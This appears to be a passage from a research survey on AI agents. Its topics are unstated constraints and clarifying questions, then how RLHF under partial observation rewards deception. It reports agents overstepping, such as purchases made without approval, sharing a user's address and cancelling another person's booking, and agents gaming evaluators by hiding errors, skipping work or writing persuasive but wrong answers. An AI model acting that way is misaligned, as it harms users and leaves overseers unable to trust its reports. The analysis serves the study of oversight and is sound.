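A user would find these broken constraints much harder to notice than unfinished work. An agent usually delivers nothing, a question or something visibly wrong when the goal is unclear, but it usually delivers what the user asked for when only a constraint is unclear. In the permissions task, for example, an agent can set every permission correctly and still fail because it opened a forbidden file of credentials on the way. The finished permissions look the same either way, so the user would have to read the log of the agent's actions to find out. Someone who judged only by results would rate the agents slightly higher with the constraint missing (77.5% completed) than with complete instructions (77.0%).

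Agents almost always failed when a constraint was missing, partly because of how the test was designed. They could not knowingly obey an unstated rule, and the tasks gave them tools that made the rules easy to break. The compliance score also does not distinguish limits that any careful person would assume from limits that nobody could guess. The results for ambiguous constraints are therefore more worrying, because those agents had at least a partial warning and still broke a rule in more than half of the runs. Compliance was 98.7% with complete instructions, which shows that the agents could follow the rules once they knew them.

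Success with complete instructions was also a poor predictor of success with incomplete ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates on the complete versions, but came fourth and fifth out of five models across the six underspecified versions. DeepSeek's V4 Flash came first with a 24.8% success rate, but it was unreliable. It succeeded at least once in three attempts on 39.9% of the underspecified tasks, and all three times on only 11.0%.

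### How much would asking recover?

To estimate what the agents' questions could have achieved, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the average result of the same agent on the complete version:

$$J^{\text{clar}} = (1 - C)\,J + C\,F$$

$J$ is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 otherwise, $C$ is 1 if the agent asked a question and 0 otherwise, and $F$ is the agent's success rate with complete instructions. If an agent fails all three attempts at an underspecified task but asks a question in one of them, and it always succeeds with complete instructions, the estimate raises its success rate from 0 to 33%.

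By this measure, answers to the agents' questions would have raised success by 15.3 points when the goal was unclear and by 8.1 points when the context was unclear. When the constraints were unclear, the gain would have been only about 3 points, bringing compliance to just 30.1%, because agents rarely asked. The answers would therefore mostly have helped agents finish work that users can already see is unfinished, while most of the hidden violations would have remained.

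The estimate is generous in assuming that any single question, whatever it is about, recovers everything missing from the instruction. But it counts only the questions that agents chose to ask, and better questions might recover far more.

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave agents real answers on longer tasks that can take dozens or hundreds of steps. They took tasks from three existing benchmarks, which cover work with many software tools, code repair, and office work in a simulated company. A language model identified the important details in each instruction and deleted one or two. They then ran trials to see whether each deletion did any harm. Of the 285 shortened instructions in the final set, agents always failed on 121, had mixed results on 94, and reliably worked out the missing detail on 70.

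Pu and colleagues then compared agents that had a tool for asking the user questions with agents that did not. Another language model, which had the original instruction, played the user and answered only questions about the deleted details. In the table, a task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Tool tasks: attempts with a question | Tool tasks solved, without and with asking | Code repair: attempts with a question | Code repairs solved, without and with asking |
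|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42%, 74% | 81% | 69%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 47%, 78% | no result | no result |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39%, 71% | 11% | 79%, 79% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 46%, 72% | 12% | 69%, 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44%, 65% | 0% | 73%, 72% |

On the tool tasks, asking recovered much of the loss, but not all. Claude Opus 4.5 had solved all of these tasks with the original instructions. The gains on the office tasks were much smaller, at 4 to 7 points.

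Poor questions may explain part of the shortfall. A language model that graded the exchanges found that GPT-5.2 asked more than it needed to in 38% of the attempts where it asked anything, while Gemini 3 Flash asked too little in 31%. The most common fault was packing several questions into one.

Vague wording can do more harm than leaving a detail out. When Pu and colleagues replaced a detail with a phrase such as "the file" instead of deleting it, agents often made a confident wrong guess. The researchers suggest that agents recognise a missing detail more easily. The AM-Bench estimates fit this for goals, where answers would have raised success by 24.1 points when the goal was missing but by only 6.6 when it was ambiguous.

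How often an agent asks for clarification also depends heavily on its setting. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 73% of its attempts at tool tasks but in only 11% of its attempts at code repair. When Pu and colleagues told it that the user was sitting beside it and waiting to answer, it asked 266 questions in 300 attempts. When they told it that the user was a busy executive, it asked 124 and recovered less of the lost progress. In AM-Bench, agents in the NullClaw harness asked in 26.6% of underspecified runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses. The harness affected the rate more than the model did. A company that deploys an agent can therefore change how readily it asks without retraining the model, but deciding when a question is worth the interruption is a separate problem.

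### Recognising ambiguity without mentioning it

An agent may fail to ask for clarification because it doesn't notice that a request is ambiguous, or because it notices and goes ahead anyway. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested whether ten language models notice ambiguity separately from how they respond to it. They took 1,000 factual questions from an existing dataset, which labels 575 of them ambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. Each model answered the questions in one test and judged whether each was ambiguous in another.

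When asked to judge whether questions were ambiguous, most of the models recognised a majority of the ambiguous ones, often 60% to 80%. When asked to answer the same questions, they almost always did so without asking for clarification. The Claude models asked most often, but on at most about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made their answers more accurate but made them ask for clarification even less often.

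The gap between recognising ambiguity and asking about it is large, but the models are worse at recognising ambiguity than they seem. Most of them also called many clear questions ambiguous, and a model that calls nearly every question ambiguous will catch most of the ambiguous ones. GPT-4 had the opposite bias. It correctly classified about 90% of the clear questions but recognised only 15% to 27% of the ambiguous ones. The answering test also told the models to answer, which gave them little encouragement to ask for clarification.

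Su and Cardie suggest that training is the cause. If the people who rate a model's responses prefer direct answers, training on those ratings, as in RLHF, teaches the model not to express uncertainty. This is plausible, but they did not test it. They also used older models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on trivia questions where a wrong guess does little harm. The newer models in LHAW asked far more often on tool tasks when they had a tool for asking, so their tendency not to ask is not fixed.

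### Questions and interruptions in real use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) covers real-world use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Across 500,000 sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more often as tasks became more complex. On the most complex tasks, it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it.

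Anthropic also used Claude to sort the reasons for 500,000 of these pauses and 500,000 interruptions. Only 13% of the pauses were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Claude most often paused to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%), and another 11% of pauses were to get approval before acting. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). In some of those cases, a question from Claude would probably have helped.

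These figures don't measure whether Claude Code asked the right questions. Anthropic says Claude Code may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as a mode for planning before acting may affect how often it asks. The data come from one company's product, which people use mostly for software engineering. AM-Bench included no Claude model, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

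Users also won't interrupt over a broken rule they haven't noticed, which is the failure AM-Bench found hardest to see. Approving each action in advance might catch it, and Claude Code requires this by default, but users tend to turn approval off as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code act without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users are still watching, since they interrupt in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

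### When an agent buys without asking

Personal agents with access to accounts and credit cards have made the same kind of mistake with people's money. The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025) describes how Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, an early agent from OpenAI, to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". Operator needed his grocery service logins to search, and these also gave it access to his saved cards. It found eggs for $5.99 on one site, but the site had a $20 minimum order, so it moved to another. After Fowler left his computer, Operator bought eggs at a total cost of $31. He learned of the purchase from a credit card app alert, according to the copy of his article in the NZ Herald.

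A similar case from October 2026 is known only second-hand. InternetUA's *ШІ-агенти зливають особисті дані та купують без дозволу* (2026), a repost from another Ukrainian site, describes a woman who wanted an agent only to find a replacement for a swimsuit she had returned. The agent skipped the usual confirmation step and bought one with her refund.

Both cases resemble a task with a missing constraint. The agent found what the person was looking for but broke a limit they had not thought to state. One could also argue that "find" already rules out buying, and that the agent misread the goal. Either way, asking the person before paying would have prevented the purchase. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, points out that a record of the payment does not prevent purchases the user never approved.

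Other unstated limits protect people's privacy and safety. Matt Robb, a consumer technology reviewer in Toronto, let Meta's agent Muse handle the sale of a keyboard. Grantham-Philips (2026) reports in *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* that Muse agreed a deal and gave the buyer Robb's home address without his knowledge. The buyer arrived late at night, and Muse messaged him from Robb's account to say that Robb was there. In September, Sood (2026) wrote in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that it was still unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or acted on permission Robb had already given. A broad permission can be ambiguous too, because letting an agent arrange a sale might or might not include letting it tell a stranger where to collect the goods.

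Accounts of the same request sometimes differ on what the user asked. An Australian man was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class, and his agent cancelled a stranger's place on the list to move him up. Schneier writes in *AI Genie in the Wild* that the man had asked whether it was possible to move to the top, in which case the agent mistook a question for an instruction. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that he asked the agent to move him up. If so, his goal was clear, but he hadn't specified that the agent should not take someone else's place.

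These stories cannot show how often agents overstep, because uneventful errands rarely make the news. Agents also make errors that clearer instructions would not have prevented. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*, describes an agent that filled a man's grocery cart and included 72 eggs, although his shopping list had no eggs on it. He then checked out the cart himself. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) reports, citing internal company posts, that Muse gave users made-up information about purchases.

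## What does a system learn when the person judging it cannot see everything?

People who rate AI systems often have only a partial view. A chatbot may answer from web pages that its user has not opened, and a coding agent may run hundreds of commands and report only that the job is done. If an agent breaks a rule on the way to a good result, the user often can't tell. In RLHF, where people's ratings train the system, a good rating then rewards everything the agent did, including what the user never saw.

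Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, start from an earlier result about a Boltzmann-rational person who can see everything. The probability that this person prefers one course of events to another reveals the difference in return between the two. Unlimited comparisons therefore determine the return of every possible course of events, up to a constant that affects no decision. The individual rewards can still differ by potential shaping, but this does not change which policy is best. Lang and colleagues then work out what happens when the person sees only part of the events.

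### Training on appearances

In their model the system sees the true state throughout, while the person sees only signals. Write $\vec{s}$ for a course of events and $\vec{o}$ for what the person sees of it. The person forms a belief $B(\vec{s} \mid \vec{o})$, a probability for each course of events that could lie behind the signals, and values what they saw at the expected return under that belief:

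$$(BG)(\vec{o}) = \sum_{\vec{s}} B(\vec{s} \mid \vec{o})\, G(\vec{s})$$

They then choose between two sets of signals by the Boltzmann formula, with these expected returns in place of the true ones:

$$P(\vec{o} \succ \vec{o}\,') = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\beta\left[(BG)(\vec{o}) - (BG)(\vec{o}\,')\right]\right)}$$

The person does not have to reason well, because $B$ can be any set of probabilities. The analysis does assume that the person's preferences stay fixed, so it does not cover systems that change what people want.

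Ordinary RLHF ignores the person's belief and treats a judgement of what they saw as a judgement of what happened. The return it learns for a course of events is therefore how good those events look to the person, $G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s}) = (BG)(\vec{o})$. Training then searches for the policy with the highest average $G_{\text{obs}}$, called $J_{\text{obs}}$, instead of the highest average true return, $J$. More comparisons do not help, because they only give a more precise estimate of how good things look. In a comment on the blog post *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang agrees that the problem would remain even if the system knew exactly how good everything looks to the person.

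Appearances can flatter the system or do it an injustice. Lang and colleagues define an overestimation error and an underestimation error for each course of events:

$$E^+(\vec{s}) = \max(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s}) - G(\vec{s})) \qquad E^-(\vec{s}) = \max(0,\; G(\vec{s}) - G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s}))$$

### A hidden installation failure

Their main example is an agent that installs software while the person reads a log. The agent first installs the drivers for a graphics card, which is worth 1 to the person. It can then stop, or try to install CUDA, a package that lets programs compute on the card. CUDA is worth 10 if the installation works and −5 if it fails. The agent can also suppress error messages, so that a failure leaves no trace in the log. A hidden failure is worth −6, because the person dislikes it slightly more than a visible one.

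Suppose the installation works half the time. If the log shows only the drivers, the person thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped there, for a return of 1, and that it hid a failure, for a return of −5, so they estimate the return at −2. If the log shows a failure, they correctly estimate the return at −4. Hiding a failure therefore lowers the actual return by 1 but raises the person's estimate by 2.

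| What the agent does after installing the drivers | True return | How good it looks | Average overestimation | Average underestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 0 | 3 |
| Tries CUDA with errors visible | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Tries CUDA with errors hidden | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

The best policy is to try CUDA with errors visible, but ordinary RLHF selects the policy that hides them, even though nobody asked for concealment and the agent need not intend to deceive. The incentive to hide errors disappears only if the person is more than 5/6 sure that a bare log conceals a failure. When Lang and colleagues trained agents in a simulation of this example, the behaviour switched exactly where the theory predicted.

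If the person is very suspicious, RLHF can also train the agent to attempt an installation it should skip. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten, and the person is 90% sure that a bare log conceals a failure. The agent should stop after installing the drivers, which returns 1, because attempting CUDA returns −2.5 on average. But stopping produces the bare log, which the person values at −4.4. Ordinary RLHF therefore trains the agent to attempt CUDA with errors visible, which will probably fail but shows the person that nothing is hidden.

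Making the judge more trusting or more suspicious would not fix this second case. If the agent hides its errors, a failed attempt leaves the same bare log as stopping, and a successful one looks much better. So as long as CUDA has any chance of working, trying with errors hidden looks better on average than stopping.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues name these two kinds of failure, both measured against the best policy. *Deceptive inflation* means that a policy has a higher average overestimation error than the best policy and looks better. *Overjustification* means that a policy has a lower average underestimation error than the best policy but is actually worse. They compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, which leaves the supervisor better informed but leaves no time to discuss what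 to do next.

Their central theorem is that if ordinary RLHF picks a policy that is not the best, and the best policy is not among those that look best, then the chosen policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof is short. The overestimation and underestimation errors account for the whole gap between how good a policy looks and how good it is, so, writing $\bar{E}$ for the averages,

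$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + \bar{E}^+(\pi) - \bar{E}^-(\pi)$$

The policy that training picks looks better than the best policy, so its $J_{\text{obs}}$ is higher, but it is actually worse, so its $J$ is lower. Its overestimation minus its underestimation, $\bar{E}^+ - \bar{E}^-$, must therefore be larger, which means it has more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. More overestimation in a policy that looks better is called deceptive inflation, and less underestimation in a policy that is worse is called overjustification.

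The theorem assumes that the same state always produces the same signal and that the system has unlimited comparisons from a person who chooses by the formula above. The result also applies to direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative to RLHF that trains a model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward function.

One policy can show both failures. In another of their examples, an agent has installed the programming language Python and can then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. This installation also works half the time, and is worth 5 if it works and −1 if it fails. By default the log records only errors, so a success leaves no message. A "verbose" option reports successes too, but the person dislikes reading the long output, which lowers the value by 1. The best policy is to install NumPy with the default log, which is worth 2 on average.

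If the person thinks silence means success with 90% probability, doing nothing looks worth 4.5, so ordinary RLHF selects an agent that skips the work and gets credit for it. This is both deceptive inflation and overjustification, because the quiet installation looked slightly worse than it was and doing nothing removes that small underestimation. If the person thinks silence means success with only 10% probability, the agent uses the verbose option, which is worth 1.5 on average, and so gives up reward to provide proof the person did not want.

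### What feedback leaves open when the system knows the person's beliefs

One problem is that ordinary RLHF uses the wrong model of the person. Suppose instead that the system knows $B$ exactly. It can treat $B$ as a matrix with a row for each set of signals and a column for each course of events. Multiplying this matrix by the true returns $G$ gives how good each set of signals looks to the person, and the system can learn that product, up to a constant, from the person's comparisons.

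The system then has to work backwards from $BG$ to $G$. If some other set of returns $G'$ satisfies $BG' = 0$, then $G + G'$ looks exactly like $G$ to the person and leads to the same comparisons. Mathematicians call everything that a matrix sends to zero its *kernel*, written $\ker B$. The system can rule out part of the kernel, because returns have to come from adding up the rewards of individual states. Write $\operatorname{im} \Gamma$ for the returns that can arise in this way. Lang and colleagues prove that a candidate $\tilde{G}$ fits all the comparisons exactly when

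$$\tilde{G} = G + G' + c, \qquad G' \in \ker B \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma$$

for some constant $c$. They call $\ker B \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma$ the *ambiguity*. If it contains only zero, the comparisons settle the return of every course of events. If it contains anything else, they do not. Unlike potential shaping, this ambiguity can change which policy is best, even in the environment where the person gave the feedback.

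The CUDA example has such an ambiguity. When the installation works, the log looks the same whether or not the agent had switched off error messages. The person's feedback therefore reveals only the average value of the two kinds of success, weighted by how likely they think each one is. If they think the two are equally likely, a reward of 10 for each fits their feedback no better than 12 for success with errors hidden and 8 for success with errors visible. Under the second pair of rewards, hiding errors is worth 4 and leaving them visible is worth 2.5, so a system that settled on those rewards would hide its errors even if it had a perfect model of the person's beliefs.

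In the NumPy example the ambiguity vanishes. Only one log has two explanations, the one that shows Python and then nothing, which could mean that the agent stopped or that it installed NumPy quietly. The other logs are clear, and they contain enough information to separate the two:

1. By comparing a log with no activity to one with an immediate failure, the system learns how much worse a failure is than stopping.
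2. It applies that difference to a log in which Python installs and NumPy then visibly fails, and so learns the value of installing Python and stopping.
3. It knows how good the unclear log looks and how far the person trusts silence, so it can solve for the value of a quiet success.

The second step works only if a failure has the same reward wherever it happens, which must be true if returns come from the rewards of states.

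Random noise in what the person sees can be less harmful than a blind spot. Lang and colleagues prove that if the person receives noisy signals of events, the noise satisfies a technical condition, and the person updates by Bayes' rule, then the person's comparisons identify the return function. This holds even if the system has no record of which signals the person received.

Lang and colleagues tested the idea on four versions of the two examples, with a simulated person whose beliefs the system knew exactly:

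| Situation | Ordinary RLHF | RLHF with the person's beliefs modelled | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA works 50% of the time, and the person is 50% sure that a bare log conceals a failure | Hides errors | Hides errors | Tries with errors visible |
| CUDA works 10% of the time, and the person is 90% sure | Tries with errors visible | Stops | Stops |
| The person takes silence about NumPy as a 90% sign of success | Does nothing | Installs quietly | Installs quietly |
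| The person takes silence as a 10% sign of success | Installs with the verbose option | Installs quietly | Installs quietly |

Modelling the person's beliefs produced the best policy in three of the four cases, and ordinary RLHF produced it in none. The theory guarantees only the two NumPy successes. Lang and colleagues attribute the third, in the second row, to luck, because the theory predicts that the ambiguity remains there. Where an ambiguity remains, modelling the beliefs could also produce a worse policy than ordinary RLHF does. Lang and colleagues construct a case in which some returns that fit the feedback lead to such policies.

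### Small errors about the person's beliefs

No system will know a person's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors are tolerable if the ambiguity contains only zero. Let $\rho$ be the size of the error in the belief matrix. If it is small enough, the error in the inferred returns satisfies

$$\|\tilde{G} - G\| \leq \rho \cdot \|G\| \cdot Q$$

where $Q$ depends on the true belief matrix. As $\rho$ shrinks to zero, so does the error in the value of every policy.

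The bound can be weak in practice because $Q$ becomes very large when $B$ maps some possible returns nearly to zero. In the NumPy example, if the person believes a silent log means a 90% chance of success, a silent log looks worth $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$ more than stopping. A system that wrongly puts that chance at 85% infers that success is worth $4.5 / 0.85 \approx 5.3$, which is close to the true value of 5. If the person's figure is instead 10% and the system puts it at 5%, the error is still five percentage points, but the system infers $0.5 / 0.05 = 10$, twice the true value. If the person believes a silent log never means success, their feedback contains no information about the value of a quiet success, and the ambiguity returns.

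### Where would a model of the person's beliefs come from?

The theory takes the person's beliefs as given, but the system would have to infer them. Beliefs differ between people and depend on what each person expects the system to do. Someone who gives the bare CUDA log a low rating may suspect a hidden failure, or may trust the agent and care a great deal about getting CUDA. Inferring both beliefs and preferences from the same ratings raises the problem Armstrong and Mindermann described, in which one piece of behaviour has two hidden causes. Lang and colleagues accept that specifying the beliefs is a major difficulty. They add that in a complex environment nobody holds a probability for every possible course of events, so the matrix $B$ does not describe anything in a real person's mind.

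Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, respond with a model that asks for less. They assume that people think in terms of *features*, such as whether some code is valid or has a security flaw. Each course of events has true feature strengths $\lambda$, the person sees it and believes in strengths $\epsilon$, and the person attaches a reward $R$ to each feature:

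$$\text{true return} = \sum_{\omega} \lambda_\omega R_\omega \qquad \text{rating} = \sum_{\omega} \epsilon_\omega R_\omega$$

The sums run over the features $\omega$. This model also covers people who can see everything but misunderstand it. In an early experiment with a simulated robot hand, evaluators watching a video sometimes thought the hand had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of it. A system that accounted for this mistake could infer that they approved of grasping the ball, not of hovering in front of it.

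One of their examples shows how misleading ratings can still be useful. Valid code is worth 2 to an evaluator and a security flaw is worth −5, but the evaluator misses the flaw in one piece of code and rates it 2. If the evaluator never notices a flaw in any code, the ratings contain no information about how they value flaws, and a system could wrongly infer that the evaluator likes flaws. But suppose the evaluator also sees a second piece of code with the same features, notices the flaw, and rates it −3. A system that knows which flaw the evaluator missed can attribute the difference of 5 to the flaw and conclude that both pieces of code are worth −3. In general, the ambiguity disappears if the features of every possible course of events are weighted sums of the feature combinations that the person believes they have seen.

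Lang and Forré then relax the requirement that the belief model be correct. A model *covers* the true one if, for any rewards the person might attach to their features, it can reproduce both the true returns and the resulting ratings. They prove that if a covering model leaves no ambiguity, the only returns that fit the person's ratings under that model are the true ones. The system can therefore use a richer list of features than the person does. But a richer model never leaves less ambiguity and can leave more, in which case the person has to rate a wider range of examples.

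Lang and Forré suggest building a covering model from the internal representations of a large AI model. Interpretability research has found that simple linear maps can often translate these representations into concepts that people understand. Such a translation into the person's own features would be enough if it also matched the person's beliefs. They have not tested this proposal experimentally, and someone would still have to establish what the person believes about each example. They illustrate this problem with a trivial model that has a single feature, "goodness". The model reproduces the person's actual returns and ratings, but to specify it the system would already need to know the returns it is trying to infer.

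Other approaches give the person more information. Lang and colleagues suggest combining many cheap ratings based on a partial view with a few expensive ones based on a full view, or letting the person ask the system about whatever matters to them. Questioning the system would avoid the need to model the person's beliefs, but someone would then have to find out how the system represents the situation and translate that into terms the person understands, which is also an unsolved problem.

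### Evidence from trained language models

The software examples are deliberately tiny. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect in language models judged by real people, who had only a partial view because their time was short. In one task, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer. In the other, a model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to test it.

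For the passages, Wen and colleagues trained the model in two runs. One used preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and the other used people's judgements of similar answers. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing each problem's two simplest tests, after a pilot study found that evaluators usually wrote two or three simple tests.

Training barely improved the share of correct answers in any of the three runs, but people approved of the answers more often and became worse at judging them:

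| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after | Judgements that were mistaken, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Passages, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

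The training made the models more persuasive. The evaluators did not try less hard, since they spent at least as long on each answer as before. In answers about the passages, the trained models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but often passed every test the evaluator tried. In one case, its program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set, while a program from before the training passed 58.3% and had errors that were easier to catch. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for being correct, accuracy improved and the wrong answers misled people far less often.

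This resembles deceptive inflation, but Lang and colleagues assume that what the person sees depends only on the state of the world. In the passage task, the model wrote much of what the evaluator read, so their theory does not fully cover it.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that bugs in the training probably produced much of the effect reported in the earlier paper. They found that the code cut each passage to 482 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), although the passages average about 5,000. They estimate that this made 86% to 88% of the questions impossible to answer. The reward models never saw the passages. When they reproduced the original training, models learned to answer with the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

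Chandna and colleagues repeated the run based on Chatbot Arena preferences, this time with the full passages, a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose, so the model earned its higher reward at least partly by being right. They attribute the original result to the missing text. But when they removed the text again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance rather than falling as the reward rose, so the choice of model or the reasoning probably mattered as well.

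The second version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They point out that common training software also cuts long texts, and say they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate judges who have no time to check a long document. Many judges do lack that time, and a reward model that cannot see the passage is an extreme case of partial observability. But the language model being trained could not see most of the passage either. In the theory, the system could follow an honest policy that would serve the person better, but it chooses another because that one looks better. A model without the text had little chance of being right, so persuasion was almost the only way to earn more reward. The passage results therefore show what can happen under badly restricted training, but are weak evidence of how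 often ordinary RLHF has this effect.

The programming result is harder to dismiss. The training code also cut about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code, but Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. The evidence is still thin, since it comes from ten students and barely reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance ($p = 0.049$). Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the study for either task.

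They also accept that training on human feedback rewards a system for misleading people. They consider this clearly true in theory and say it has already happened in deployed products. In those cases, the companies had trained on feedback from ordinary users rather than ratings from the annotators who usually supply the comparisons for RLHF.

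## What does a system get wrong when it cannot see what the person knows?

When Maya's coffee runs out, she drinks tea. A system that sees only what she drinks, and does not consider that coffee can run out, treats the tea as an ordinary choice and assigns an 88% probability to her preferring it. People act on facts, beliefs and options that an AI system cannot see, although people who rate a system may also see less than it does.

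A system can allow for a hidden fact by giving it a probability. Suppose it thinks there is a 30% chance that the coffee has run out, which would leave tea as Maya's only choice. The probability that she takes tea is then $0.7 \times 0.88 + 0.3 \approx 0.92$ if she prefers tea and $0.7 \times 0.12 + 0.3 \approx 0.38$ if she prefers coffee. If she takes tea once, the probability that she prefers tea rises from 50% to about 71%. If the system looked in the tin and found it empty, her choice would not be evidence of her preference, and the probability would stay at 50%.

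The system also needs to know how long a shortage lasts. Suppose Maya drinks tea five mornings in a row:

| What the system assumes | Probability that she prefers tea, after one tea | After five teas |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee never runs out | 88% | Over 99.99% |
| Each morning has its own 30% chance of a shortage | 71% | 99% |
| There is a 30% chance that the coffee ran out before the first morning and nobody has replaced it | 71% | 69% |

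In the last row, seeing the person choose tea again adds almost no evidence that they prefer it. Even a tea lover would take coffee on about one morning in eight if there were any, so tea every morning suggests that the coffee tin is empty. The probability of an empty tin rises from 46% after the first tea to 62% after the fifth. A system that treats the five mornings as separate evidence, when one hidden cause may explain them all, will be far too confident.

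### Inferring beliefs and goals together

Maya can also be mistaken about the facts. Suppose the system knows that the tin is empty and she doesn't. She opens the coffee cupboard, finds no coffee and makes tea. Assume she chooses a cupboard the way she chooses a drink, so she opens the coffee cupboard 88% of the time if she prefers coffee and 12% of the time if she prefers tea. The system should then be 88% sure that she prefers coffee, even though she made tea. To conclude this, it has to consider what she believed when she opened the cupboard.

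The general method gives a probability to each combination of goal and beliefs. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) writes it as

$$P(g, b_{0:T} \mid a_{1:T}) \propto \sum_{s_{0:T}} P(g)\,P(s_0)\,P(b_0 \mid s_0) \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(a_t \mid b_{t-1}, g)\,P(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_t)\,P(b_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $g$ is the person's goal, $b_t$ their belief at step $t$, $a_t$ their action and $s_t$ the true state. The three factors in the product are the probability that someone with this belief and goal would take the action, the probability that the action would lead to the next state, and the probability that the person would then hold the next belief. The sum covers every possible sequence of true states, because the system may not know those either. Cognitive scientists call this approach Bayesian theory of mind. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes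 it as treating people as planners who act on beliefs that may be false.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) presents a model that infers what a simulated walker wants for lunch. The walker takes a long route past a closed noodle shop and eats at a vegetarian café. The walker may have wanted noodles and believed the shop was open, or may have wanted the café all along and taken the long way to avoid a tempting doughnut shop. The walker may also have moved erratically. The model gives each explanation a probability by jointly considering the walker's preferences, beliefs, degree of randomness and tendency to give in to nearby temptations.

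When Evans and colleagues asked 40 people to explain the same walk, the model's three most plausible kinds of explanation matched theirs. In another test, the walker ate at a doughnut shop twice and at the café once, after a detour. A model that did not account for temptation inferred that the walker preferred doughnuts. The full model gave a 59% probability to a preference for the café, and 54% of 50 people also chose the café, which is close enough to an even split to be chance. Because the walker was imaginary and had no real preference, these comparisons measure agreement with human judges rather than accuracy.

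The number of combinations grows quickly because the system has to pair every goal with every possible belief. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) avoids some of this work in a setting where a robot and a person see a construction from different sides. A language model generates plausible actions for each target the person might have in mind, and the robot compares them with what the person did, so it does not have to compute the best plan for every target.

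Inferring beliefs and goals together brings back the problem Armstrong and Mindermann described, because a strange belief and a strange goal can explain the same action. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, avoid it by learning the two separately. They first watch a person perform tasks with known goals, so any odd behaviour must come from how the person thinks the world works. They then hold that model of the person's beliefs fixed while inferring the goal of a new task. The first stage needs several tasks, because a belief that every action leads straight to the goal could explain any behaviour on a single task.

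Twelve people tried this in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. They crashed often, as if they underestimated gravity. The method inferred that their actions would have made more sense in a slower version of the game. An assistant then used that slower version to work out where each player expected a thruster to take the craft, and chose the action that would take it there in the real game. Players landed successfully more often and crashed less. Their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

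This is good evidence that the method can help people, but weaker evidence that it found their beliefs. The assistant cut the craft's average speed by 30%, which would probably help anyone. Reddy and colleagues also point out that people might know the true physics and plan with a simplified version because it takes less effort. Their simulations more directly support learning in two stages. Learning rewards and beliefs at the same time did better than chance, but much worse than learning the beliefs first.

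The two-stage method assumes that the person's beliefs stay the same, but people usually learn as they go. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* studies people who act poorly at first and then improve. It proves that some methods can recover their rewards under certain assumptions about how they learn, while in other cases no such guarantee is possible.

### Choosing between unfinished stories

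People's beliefs also affect the comparisons used in RLHF. The method of Christiano and colleagues assumes that people judge a short clip by the rewards within it, but someone watching half a chess game will also think about who is likely to win. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, compare three models of what people judge:

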